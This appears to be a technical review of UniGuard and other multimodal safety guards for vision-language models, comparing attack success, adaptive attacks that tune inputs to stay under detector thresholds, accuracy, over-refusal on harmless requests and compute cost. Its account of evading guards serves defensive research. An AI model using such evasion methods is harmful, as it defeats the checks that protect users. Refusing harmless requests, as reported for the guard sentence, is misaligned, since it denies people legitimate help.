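Current classifiers miss most of these cases. When Wang and colleagues ran 15 models as guards on SIUO in 2026, the models caught 39% of cases on average, and the best caught 73%. OmniGuard, a classifier from Zhu and colleagues, caught 8% in its 7-billion-parameter version and 5% in its smaller version.

This evidence about classifiers applies only indirectly to UniGuard, which has to make the model less likely to respond harmfully to a harmful combination of image and text, not recognise the combination. Its training gives little reason to expect that it will. The image guard was trained on an attack image with no user request. For the text guard, Oh and colleagues say that the token search uses no image tokens, but a few lines later they say that the image guard is in place during this training so that the text can "capture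 cross-modal information". It isn't clear how the text could do so if the search leaves out the image. Even if it did, the image would be an attack pattern, so the training would still include no case in which a picture changes the meaning of a request.

Noise of a limited size also leaves the bottles in the photograph recognisable, and a recipe has little in common with the threats and insults in the toxic corpus. So the trained parts probably have little effect on the cook's request.

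The written sentence may do better. VLSU, one of Yeon and colleagues' benchmarks, tests harm spread across image and text. On its harmful queries, without any further attack, the sentence cut harmful answers from 36.8% to 13.6%, a proportional reduction similar to that on MM-SafetyBench. This is plausible because the model processes the image and request together, and the sentence concerns the answer, where the harm would appear. But they report one figure for all the harmful queries, which doesn't show how the sentence performs on pairs like those in SIUO, where the image and text are each harmless alone.

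FlowGuard itself is designed to detect unusual combinations. It runs the model three times, with the text alone, with the image alone and with both, and compares the probabilities for the first token of the answer. One of its four measures is

$$S = \frac{H_{\text{text}} + H_{\text{image}}}{2} - H_{\text{both}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about that token. In a harmless request, the image usually makes the text clearer and the text makes the image clearer, so the model is less uncertain with both and $S$ is positive. In a test of 200 attacks on both halves at once, $S$ averaged −0.31, compared with +0.42 for matched harmless inputs.

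A detector fitted only to harmless examples blocks inputs whose measures look unusual. With this detector, 3.1% of VLSU's direct queries still got a harmful answer. UniGuard can't do anything comparable, because it makes the same addition whether or not the image and text fit together.

### When attackers know about the guard

Oh and colleagues assume that only developers and administrators can see the final prompt, which they say keeps attackers away from it. This is partly reasonable for a service that runs on a company's own computers. A user uploads an image and gets text back, so the noisy version of the image never leaves the company.

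The written sentence, however, has been public since the paper appeared. The noise and the optimised tokens could stay private, but they were made with an open model, a public list of strings and published settings. Anyone with these could train a similar guard and study it, although nobody seems to know whether attacks on the copy would also work on the original. A model can also reveal a guard's text in its answers, as sometimes happened with Zhou and colleagues' suffix.

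An attacker may not need to see the guard, since the answers show which attempts get through. One of the text attacks in Yeon and colleagues' test keeps rewriting a request until it works. This attack succeeded 41.0% of the time on MM-SafetyBench with the written sentence and 53.4% without it.

Because UniGuard is the same for every user, an attack that gets past it once will probably keep working until the developer changes the guard. Training a new guard is easier than retraining the model, and a developer could rotate several guards. Keeping the guard secret does not help if people can download the model, because anyone running their own copy can leave the guard out.

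Researchers have repeatedly found that defences that stop existing attacks do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. For example, Mo and colleagues' learned prefix protected Vicuna much less once attackers could optimise against it. Oh and colleagues report no such test of UniGuard. They tested it on images that weren't in its training data, but those images were generated without taking the guard into account. They warn that relying on a single defence leaves developers exposed to new kinds of attack.

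Yeon and colleagues tested FlowGuard against an attacker who knew how it worked. When the attacker made no effort to look normal, the attack succeeded against the model 94.5% of the time, but its average anomaly score was 0.82, above the 0.5 at which FlowGuard blocks a request. When the attacker concentrated on looking normal, the average score fell to 0.48 and the success rate fell to 6.8%.

The nearest setting in between had a score of 0.61 and a success rate of 42.1%, so an attacker just below the threshold could probably do somewhat better than 6.8%. A stronger test is also possible, because the attacker imitated an average harmless input instead of looking for the limit of what the detector allows. Still, this test is stronger than any published for UniGuard. A comparable test of UniGuard would let the attacker optimise against LLaVA with the noise and text already in place.

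### Ordinary questions about images

To check whether the guard interferes with normal use, Oh and colleagues asked LLaVA 1,000 questions from A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs. These are the shares it answered correctly:

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| UniGuard, optimised text | 0.818 |
| 3×3 blur | 0.801 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.795 |
| Compression | 0.781 |
| UniGuard, written sentence | 0.772 |
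| DiffPure | 0.412 |

With 1,000 questions, two equally good defences can easily differ by about 3.5 points by chance if their errors are independent. The margin is probably smaller here because every defence was tested on the same questions. The blur and the guard with optimised text are both hard to distinguish from no defence, but the guard with the written sentence seems to reduce accuracy. With DiffPure, the model gets more than half the questions wrong.

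Strangely, the optimised text, a string of odd tokens, barely lowers accuracy, while a plain English sentence lowers it by nearly five points. Oh and colleagues suggest that the noise may hide details in the picture and that the optimised text may confuse the model. Neither explanation fits the table very well, because both versions contain the same noise and the one with the optimised text lost almost no accuracy.

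The sentence seems the more likely cause, but it does less damage on its own. When Yeon and colleagues used it without noise, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 78.2% on VQAv2, a standard set of image questions, and from 56.2% to 55.4% on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people. Perhaps the sentence and the noise interfere with each other. The sentence's position could also matter, because an instruction about harm at the end of the prompt might distract a model from how it should format its answer. Oh and colleagues note that a developer can move the text guard within the prompt for different tasks.

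In their safety tests, Oh and colleagues set the noise bound at 64/255, which allows each pixel to change by up to a quarter of its range. Changes that large make it hard to accept their claim that noise within the bound preserves the image's integrity. On MM-Vet, which tests several skills with images, they report small losses at the smaller bounds of 16/255 and 32/255, with recognition and language generation falling the most. They may therefore have measured safety and usefulness with guards of different strengths.

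The image guard protected LLaVA much less at 32/255 than at 64/255. If adding text also removed a third of the remaining harmful answers at the lower strength, the complete guard would leave about 35% rather than 25%. A developer who chooses the lower strength to keep losses on MM-Vet small should probably expect something closer to 35%.

*DAVSP* reports a less favourable result on MM-Vet, where UniGuard lowered LLaVA's score by nearly a quarter. Both teams name language generation as a weak point, so that finding is fairly credible. The much larger overall drop in *DAVSP*'s test could come from a larger noise bound or from other differences in setup.

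Oh and colleagues found that raising the noise bound further, to 128/255, could reduce accuracy on harmless tasks, and they describe 64/255 as a good balance. Checking this would require running the attack tests as well as A-OKVQA and MM-Vet on the same guard at each noise bound, then plotting the harm prevented against the accuracy lost.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Standard image questions are an easy test for needless refusals, because few mention anything sensitive. MOSSBench consists of harmless requests that models often refuse because something in them sounds or looks dangerous. A made-up example is a photograph of a kitchen knife with a question about how to sharpen it.

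Yeon and colleagues found that the written sentence lowered LLaVA's accuracy on MOSSBench from 82.1% to 65.4%. About a fifth of the requests that the model had handled properly went wrong once the sentence was added. The average loss across MOSSBench, VQAv2 and VizWiz was 6.2 points, nearly all of it from MOSSBench.

Yeon and colleagues attribute the fall to excessive caution, where the model refuses safe requests because they contain sensitive language. This seems right, because the sentence doesn't define harmful content. The model has to infer what counts as harmful, and a weak model will often rely on individual words. This would also explain why the same sentence works quite well on direct harmful requests, which tend to use sensitive words openly.

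In these tests, Llama Guard 4 missed less harm than the sentence and disturbed fewer harmless requests. With Llama Guard 4, 6.2% of direct requests in MM-SafetyBench got a harmful answer, compared with 14.8% with the sentence. Accuracy on MOSSBench was 74.8% with Llama Guard 4 and 65.4% with the sentence. The two were nearly equal on ordinary image questions. The sentence's main advantage is that it needs no second model.

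FlowGuard had the highest accuracy of any defence on MOSSBench, at 79.5%. But it did slightly worse than the sentence on the two ordinary sets, scoring 77.1% on VQAv2 and 53.8% on VizWiz.

The trained version of UniGuard could behave differently on MOSSBench. Its optimised tokens aren't an English instruction, so they may cause fewer refusals. They could also cause less obvious errors, such as a vague or softened answer about the knife, which a test that only counts refusals would miss. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict filters could suppress satire, artistic expression or nuanced conversation, but they didn't test such requests.

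Classifiers have not solved this problem either. The 15 models Wang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged an average of 46% of harmless image-text pairs with jailbreak-like wording. They caught an average of only 39% of the harmful pairs in SIUO, which have innocent wording, so they flagged the harmless pairs more often than the harmful ones.

The models with the fewest false alarms also missed the most harmful pairs. The two versions of OmniGuard flagged just 2% and 3% of the harmless pairs but caught hardly any of the harmful ones in SIUO. The model that caught the most in SIUO, 73%, wrongly flagged 74% of the harmless pairs. Other models balanced the two errors better. For example, MiMo-V2.5, a much larger general-purpose model, caught 58% and wrongly flagged 25%. This suggests that limited understanding causes some of the trade-off, and that a more capable model can reduce both errors.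 UniGuard adds no understanding of its own, so it depends on that of the frozen model.

### Fluency

A guard can also make answers less fluent without making them wrong or causing a refusal. Oh and colleagues measured this with perplexity, where a higher figure means stranger text:

| Model and attack | No defence | Written sentence | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, stronger | 21.84 | 4.90 | 61.6 or 6.16 |
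| LLaVA 1.5, weaker | 4.55 | 5.53 | 28.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, stronger | 136.80 | 17.73 | 73.72 |
| MiniGPT-4, weaker | 84.73 | 10.53 | 16.92 |
| InstructBLIP, stronger | 3.14 | 3.07 | 2.97 |
| InstructBLIP, weaker | 6.31 | 3.00 | 4.71 |

The first row has two values for the optimised text because Oh and colleagues report the same result as 61.6 in one place and 6.16 in another, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. The error affects the conclusion, since 61.6 would mean the guard makes LLaVA's answers nearly three times as surprising as with no defence, while 6.16 would mean it makes them much less surprising. The larger value fits better with the 28.3 under the weaker attack and with the paper's remark that the optimised text makes answers less fluent.

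Whichever value is correct, the optimised text produced stranger answers than the written sentence in five of the six rows, and in the other row the two differed by 0.1. This supports Oh and colleagues' advice to choose the written sentence when fluency matters.

Lower perplexity isn't always an improvement, however. Stock refusals are very predictable text, so a guard that makes the model refuse more often can lower the average without improving any answer. These figures also come entirely from answers to attack prompts, so they don't measure whether the guard worsens the prose in answers to harmless requests, such as describing a holiday photograph. The losses in language generation on MM-Vet are better evidence of that.

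### How rare attacks change the balance

Oh and colleagues argue that the guard's gain in robustness, which they put at 50 to 55%, far outweighs an accuracy loss of 0.2% or 5.9%. These losses are relative. The 5.9% loss is a drop from 0.820 to 0.772, or 4.8 percentage points. The bigger problem is that the guard helps only against attacks but lowers accuracy on harmless requests, and most services presumably receive far more of those.

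Let $q$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $m$ the share of these for which the guard prevents a harmful answer, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it spoils. If one harmful answer is as bad as $k$ spoiled ones, the guard is worth having when

$$k\,q\,m > (1-q)\,f$$

Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack like those in Oh's tests. The complete guard with the written sentence prevents a harmful answer in about 56% of attacks and spoils the answers to 4.8% of ordinary questions. In a thousand requests, it therefore prevents 0.56 harmful answers and spoils about 48 harmless ones, so it is worth having only if $k$, the number of spoiled answers that preventing one harmful answer is worth, is above 86. With optimised text and a loss of 0.2 percentage points on ordinary questions, the threshold falls to about 4. But 1,000 questions are too few to measure a difference of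 0.2 points, and if the true loss were 3 points, the threshold would be about 53.

The same calculation for the sentence alone, using Yeon and colleagues' figures for direct harmful requests, gives 51 if all the harmless requests resemble VQAv2 and about 710 if they all resemble MOSSBench. A real service would fall somewhere in between, and one that answers questions about medicine or crime would be closer to 710 than one that describes holiday photographs.

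Many people would accept a $k$ of several hundred for answers that help someone cause serious injury, but few would accept it for a swearword. Oh and colleagues' attack success rate doesn't distinguish between these harms, so a developer would need a separate $m$ for each kind of harm before deciding whether the guard is worth its errors.

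## What the guard costs to run

Oh and colleagues say that UniGuard adds minimal overhead at run time because it needs no backward passes or gradient calculations, but they report no timings. A backward pass calculates how a model's output would change if its inputs or weights changed slightly, and takes about twice as much computation as running the model normally.

The fact that the guard needs no gradients to check a prompt is weak support for their claim. Llama Guard 4 doesn't need them either, and it is a second model with 12 billion parameters. Avoiding gradients only means that a guard takes less compute than the few defences that need them for every prompt, such as GradSafe. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves GradSafe out of its efficiency comparison for that reason. Still, the claim is probably right, as a rough calculation shows.

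### Counting operations

A common rule of thumb is that a language model performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, that is 14 billion operations per token. Its vision encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. Suppose the system prompt and the question take another 84 tokens and the answer takes 200. The whole request then needs

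$$2 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (576 + 84 + 200) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{13}$$

operations, or 12 trillion. A 16-token suffix, the length that Oh and colleagues prefer, adds 16 tokens to 860, which is 1.9%. The written sentence is about ten tokens long and adds a little over 1%.

The image guard adds one number to each of the 338,688 pixel values in an image of this size. These additions make up about one part in 36 million of the total computation. The noisy image still takes up 576 tokens, so the model itself does no extra computation.

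The rule leaves out the vision encoder, which runs with or without the guard. It also leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the square of the text's length, which is small for a request this short.

The suffix's share depends mostly on how long everything else is. It falls to about 1% with answers of 1,024 tokens, the longest that Oh and colleagues allowed, and rises to nearly 6% for the same question without an image.

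Oh and colleagues recommend the written sentence partly because it takes less computation. At run time, it uses about six fewer tokens than the optimised suffix, which saves 0.7% of the operations in this example. Any larger saving must come from skipping the token search during training.

### What other defences add

The same rule gives rough figures for several other defences, all for the request described above:

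| Defence | Extra work | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|
| Image guard | 338,688 additions | practically none |
| Linear probe on one layer | about 8,000 operations per token | practically none |
| Written sentence | about 10 tokens | 1% |
| Optimised text guard | 16 tokens | 2% |
| FlowGuard | two more readings, about 700 tokens in total | 80% |
| Guard classifier with 12 billion parameters | 660 tokens on a larger model | 130% |
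| Ten copies of the request | nine more full requests | 900% |

The 130% figure for the classifier is based on it reading the same 660 tokens as the main model. It would also have to read its own instructions and write a short verdict, so the figure is probably a little low. A smaller classifier would use proportionally less compute.

The last row of the table, for SmoothLLM, uses ten copies as an example because Oh and colleagues don't give the number they used. If the image comes before the text and is the same in every copy, a server can process it once and share the result, which reduces the overhead to about 300%. The overhead is still high because the model has to generate ten separate answers.

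A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a request. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. LLaVA's language model represents a token with 4,096 numbers at each layer, so scoring 860 tokens takes about 7 million operations, roughly 30,000 times fewer than the 16-token suffix needs.

The table's figure for FlowGuard holds only if the software reuses FlowGuard's run on the text and image together as the start of the normal answer. If the software repeats that work, FlowGuard adds about 160%, which is more than the classifier adds.

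Blurring the image also adds very little computation, since a 3×3 blur takes about 3 million multiplications. On LLaVA, it stopped about as many attacks as the image guard did, so computation is no reason to prefer learned noise to a blur. VLGuard's fine-tuning changes the values of the model's weights but not their number, so it adds no operations when the model runs.

Diffusion cleaning is harder to include in the table because image generators don't follow the rule of 2 operations per parameter. Oh and colleagues note that DiffPure's running time grows in proportion to the number of diffusion steps, making it a poor choice where users expect immediate answers.

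### From operations to waiting time

Latency, the time a user waits, depends on memory speed as well as the number of operations. A model reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so its reading speed is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic. It writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch all of the model's weights from memory again. With only one user, this fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic.

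Oh and colleagues used Nvidia A100 chips. At best, an A100 performs about 300 trillion operations per second and reads about 2 trillion bytes per second from memory. LLaVA's 7 billion weights take up 14 billion bytes at the usual precision. Reading the 660-token prompt therefore takes at least 30 milliseconds. Writing each token of the answer takes at least 7 milliseconds, or 1.4 seconds for the whole answer. Writing the answer takes less than a quarter of the operations but about 98% of the time.

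The 16-token suffix adds less than a millisecond, about 0.05% of the wait. A 12-billion-parameter classifier would need about 50 milliseconds to read the prompt and 12 milliseconds for each token of its verdict. The classifier would more than double the operations but lengthen the wait by only about 5%. A developer could hide that delay by running the classifier on another chip while the main model starts its answer. All of these times are too low because real software falls well short of these limits, but the proportions should be about right for a single user.

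A company that serves many users cares more about throughput, the total number of tokens its chips produce per second. When a server answers many requests together, it fetches the weights once for the whole group, so arithmetic takes a larger share of the time. The percentages in the table are therefore a better guide to what a busy company pays than to what a user notices.

Guards also take up memory, which limits how many requests a chip can handle at once. The image guard is a single array of less than a megabyte. The suffix adds about 8 megabytes of intermediate results that LLaVA stores per request. A 12-billion-parameter classifier needs about 24 gigabytes for its weights, a large part of an A100's memory.

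### Where the text guard sits

A language model's intermediate results for a token depend only on that token and those before it. If every request begins with the same text, a server can therefore use prefix caching, which means computing the results for that text once, storing them and reusing them.

UniGuard's suffix comes after the user's text, so the computation for it depends on what the user wrote, and the server has to repeat it for every request. To be cached across users, a text guard would have to come before both the user's text and the image, because both differ between users. The 15-token prefix that Mo and colleagues trained could be cached if a developer placed it there.

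Caching a guard this short saves at most 2% of the operations, which is too little to justify moving it to the beginning of the prompt. Oh and colleagues optimised their tokens for the end, and the tokens might protect the model less well elsewhere. Caching matters much more for long written instructions. A 2,000-token safety policy would more than triple the operations in the example request if the server had to process it every time.

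The suffix can also interfere with caching in longer conversations. Suppose a developer attaches it only to the latest message and removes it from earlier ones. The stored results for the model's first answer were computed with the suffix before it, so removing the suffix makes them invalid. The server then has to process all 200 tokens of the answer again, which takes more than ten times as much computation as processing the suffix. Leaving the suffix in earlier messages avoids this.

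### Longer and shorter answers

A guard can affect computation and waiting time more by changing the length of answers than by adding its own tokens. If it made the 200-token answer 10% longer, the extra 20 tokens would add 2.3% to the operations and at least 140 milliseconds to the wait, about 200 times the delay from reading the suffix. If the guard led to a 30-token refusal instead, it would save about 20% of the operations and 1.2 seconds.

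Oh and colleagues don't report how long the answers were. In their Valentine's Day example, the guard shortens the continuation from 56 words to 31, but one example isn't enough to estimate the average. Milder answers aren't necessarily shorter, and adding a warning to every answer would make them longer. Gibberish could use the most compute, because a model producing it may not stop until it reaches the length limit.

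Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so the guard's effect on their answers matters most to the total computation. With the written sentence, UniGuard spoiled 4.8% of LLaVA's answers to ordinary image questions. If each of those users asked once more, the repeated requests would add nearly 5% to the number of operations, about four times as much as the sentence itself adds. Measuring the added computation properly would therefore require running ordinary traffic with and without the guard and comparing total tokens.

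### A measurement of 1.1 seconds

Yeon and colleagues timed several defences, including UniGuard's written sentence without the image noise. Their times include each defence's own computation but leave out the model's generation of the answer:

| Defence | What it computes | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| UniGuard's written sentence | adds the sentence to the prompt | 1.1 s |
| FlowGuard | runs the model on text, image and both | 1.3 s |
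| Llama Guard 4 | runs a second model and reads its verdict | 2.3 s |
| MirrorCheck | describes the image, generates a new one from the description and compares the two | 4.5 s |
| CIDER | compares the image with eight denoised versions | 8.5 s |

The figure for UniGuard is puzzling because, if the times exclude generation, there is almost nothing left to measure. Joining two strings takes a few millionths of a second, and reading ten more tokens should take about a millisecond.

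Yeon and colleagues don't explain the 1.1 seconds or name the hardware. The only step the paper's appendix lists is appending the sentence to each query.

UniGuard's 1.1 seconds may include the model's normal reading of the image and prompt, which happens with or without a guard. If so, that reading takes up nearly all of the time. FlowGuard's times give some support to this. It has three inputs but takes only 0.2 seconds longer than UniGuard, which could happen if the software processed the three together, since a batch can take only slightly longer than one input. If the software processed them one after another, each would take about 0.4 seconds, and a single reading couldn't account for UniGuard's 1.1.

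The time may also include writing part of the answer. Yeon and colleagues plot each time against an F1 score, which measures how well a method separates harmful inputs from harmless ones, and they give UniGuard a score of 0.72. But UniGuard never labels an input, so they may have inferred its score from whether the model refused. In that case, the model would have had to write at least the beginning of an answer.

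Subtracting the time for LLaVA without any defence, measured in the same way, from 1.1 seconds would give UniGuard's actual overhead. I expect it to be close to zero.

The other times also seem to reflect slow software. FlowGuard takes 1.3 seconds to examine the first token of the answer, 3.9 seconds for three tokens and 12.8 for ten. If the software stored intermediate results, each further token should take a small fraction of the first token's time. The nearly constant time per token suggests that it processed the whole prompt again for each one. Llama Guard 4's 2.3 seconds is also many times longer than an A100 should need. The measurements are good evidence that the two diffusion-based methods are slow, but they aren't a reliable way to predict delays on a well-run server.

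### Measurements on a busy server

Lin and colleagues, a team led by Alibaba, measured overhead under more realistic conditions. Their guard, PGuard, uses the internal states of a frozen model to score risk both while the model processes a prompt and while it generates the answer. They ran PGuard in SGLang, a program that companies use to serve language models to many users.

In the main test, the server handled eight requests at a time, with prompts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and answers of 512 tokens. Runs with and without the guard alternated on the same machine. The largest of the three models tested was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion for each token. PGuard lowered its throughput by 0.82% to 2.26%, depending on the guard version and prompt length.

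The guard increased the wait for the first token by at most 3.56% and the time for each later token by at most 3.07% across all three models. In a few cases, the server ran up to 0.9% faster with the guard than without it. The guard can't speed up the model, so differences of about one percentage point are probably noise.

These losses are small, but far greater than the arithmetic alone would suggest. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to coordination. The chip may have to pause while the software copies a risk score to the main processor, and each small calculation needs its own start command. For one version of PGuard, copying the scores without making the chip wait cut the throughput loss from 2.9–4.1% to 1.2–1.8%, depending on the model. Counting operations can therefore badly underestimate the slowdown from a guard that exchanges data with the serving software at every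 step. UniGuard is less affected by this overhead because it finishes its work before the model starts.

Lin and colleagues also compared guards on a fully loaded chip, where every operation a guard performs takes time away from users' requests. Running a second large guard model raised total processing time to as much as 2.7 times that of the unguarded model. Earlier guards that read internal states added 4% to 18%, while PGuard added 3.6% for text and 1.9% for requests with images. The factor of 2.7 is not far from the 2.3 calculated from the operation count for a 12-billion-parameter classifier, although the models and prompts were different.

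Neither Oh's team nor Yeon's tested UniGuard on a fully loaded server. With the prompts and answers from Lin and colleagues' main test, 16 more tokens would increase the number of operations by 0.2% to 0.6%. UniGuard would therefore probably need somewhat less computation than PGuard. But few developers would choose between them because of such a small difference, especially as PGuard also flags requests that look dangerous.

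### Guards in deployed systems

Anthropic's first large guard system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check prompts and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it less practical to deploy. To catch harmful answers that look innocent without the prompt, they first switched to a single classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, which used about 50% more computation than the original pair.

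Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic would have cost 100 units, the cascade cost about 33 for the first stage and 10 for the second, which matches their report that the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. Together with newer models and faster software, the cascade made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier.

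Most of the remaining compute went to running a separate model on every conversation, so a linear probe replaced the first stage. The final system used less than 1/40 of the compute of the single classifier. In a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without blocking anything, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

These ratios put the final overhead at roughly 0.9% (23% × 1.5 ÷ 40). This could easily be off by a factor of two or more, because the 23% comes from an earlier system and the ratios involve several different models. Still, it suggests that Anthropic can check every conversation with about as much extra compute as UniGuard's written sentence adds to a short request. Anthropic's system covers a much narrower range of harm, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

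Google has taken a similar approach. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. The researchers estimate that monitoring every request with a language model about as capable as Gemini could double the cost. They instead tested a cascade in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. The cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

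If full monitoring adds 100% overhead, a fiftieth of that is 2%, the same as UniGuard's optimised suffix adds in the example request. The saving depends on how often the probe's result is uncertain. An attacker who sent many borderline requests would increase the overhead, because the language model would have to check more of them. UniGuard's overhead stays the same whatever users send. Kramár and colleagues also found that their probes generalised poorly from short prompts to long ones until they changed the probes' design, so a probe that takes little compute to run may still need considerable development work.

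Anthropic's and Google's systems both score the conversation and leave the prompt unchanged, so neither uses a learned fixed input. Other companies may use one, but users can't see what a company adds to their prompts on its own servers. System prompts often include fixed safety instructions written by people, so a developer who wanted to try learned tokens could put them there.

Anthropic and Google more likely chose probes because a probe produces a score than because of running costs, since UniGuard would be about as cheap to run. The developer can use the score to set a threshold, keep a record and send doubtful cases to a better classifier. A probe also lets harmless requests reach the model unchanged. When Oh and colleagues published UniGuard in 2024, it had the clear advantage of costing less to run than a second large model. By 2026, a company that runs its own model had other cheap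 ways to guard it.

A developer with access to a model only through its vendor's public interface can't use probes, because they require reading the model's internal states. UniGuard's low cost is still an advantage there, since the vendor would charge for 16 more tokens per request and nothing for the learned noise added to the image. But the developer would have to send images in a lossless format, which makes the files larger, and any resizing by the vendor could damage the noise.

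A company that runs its own model could also combine the two approaches by applying UniGuard only to requests that a probe flags. The model would then read those prompts a second time, with the noise and suffix added. If the probe flagged 1% of requests, the second reading would add about 0.8% to the total operations, less than adding the suffix to every request. The other 99% would avoid the noise and the resulting loss of accuracy. Oh and colleagues didn't test this combination, and it would protect the model only against attacks that the probe flags.
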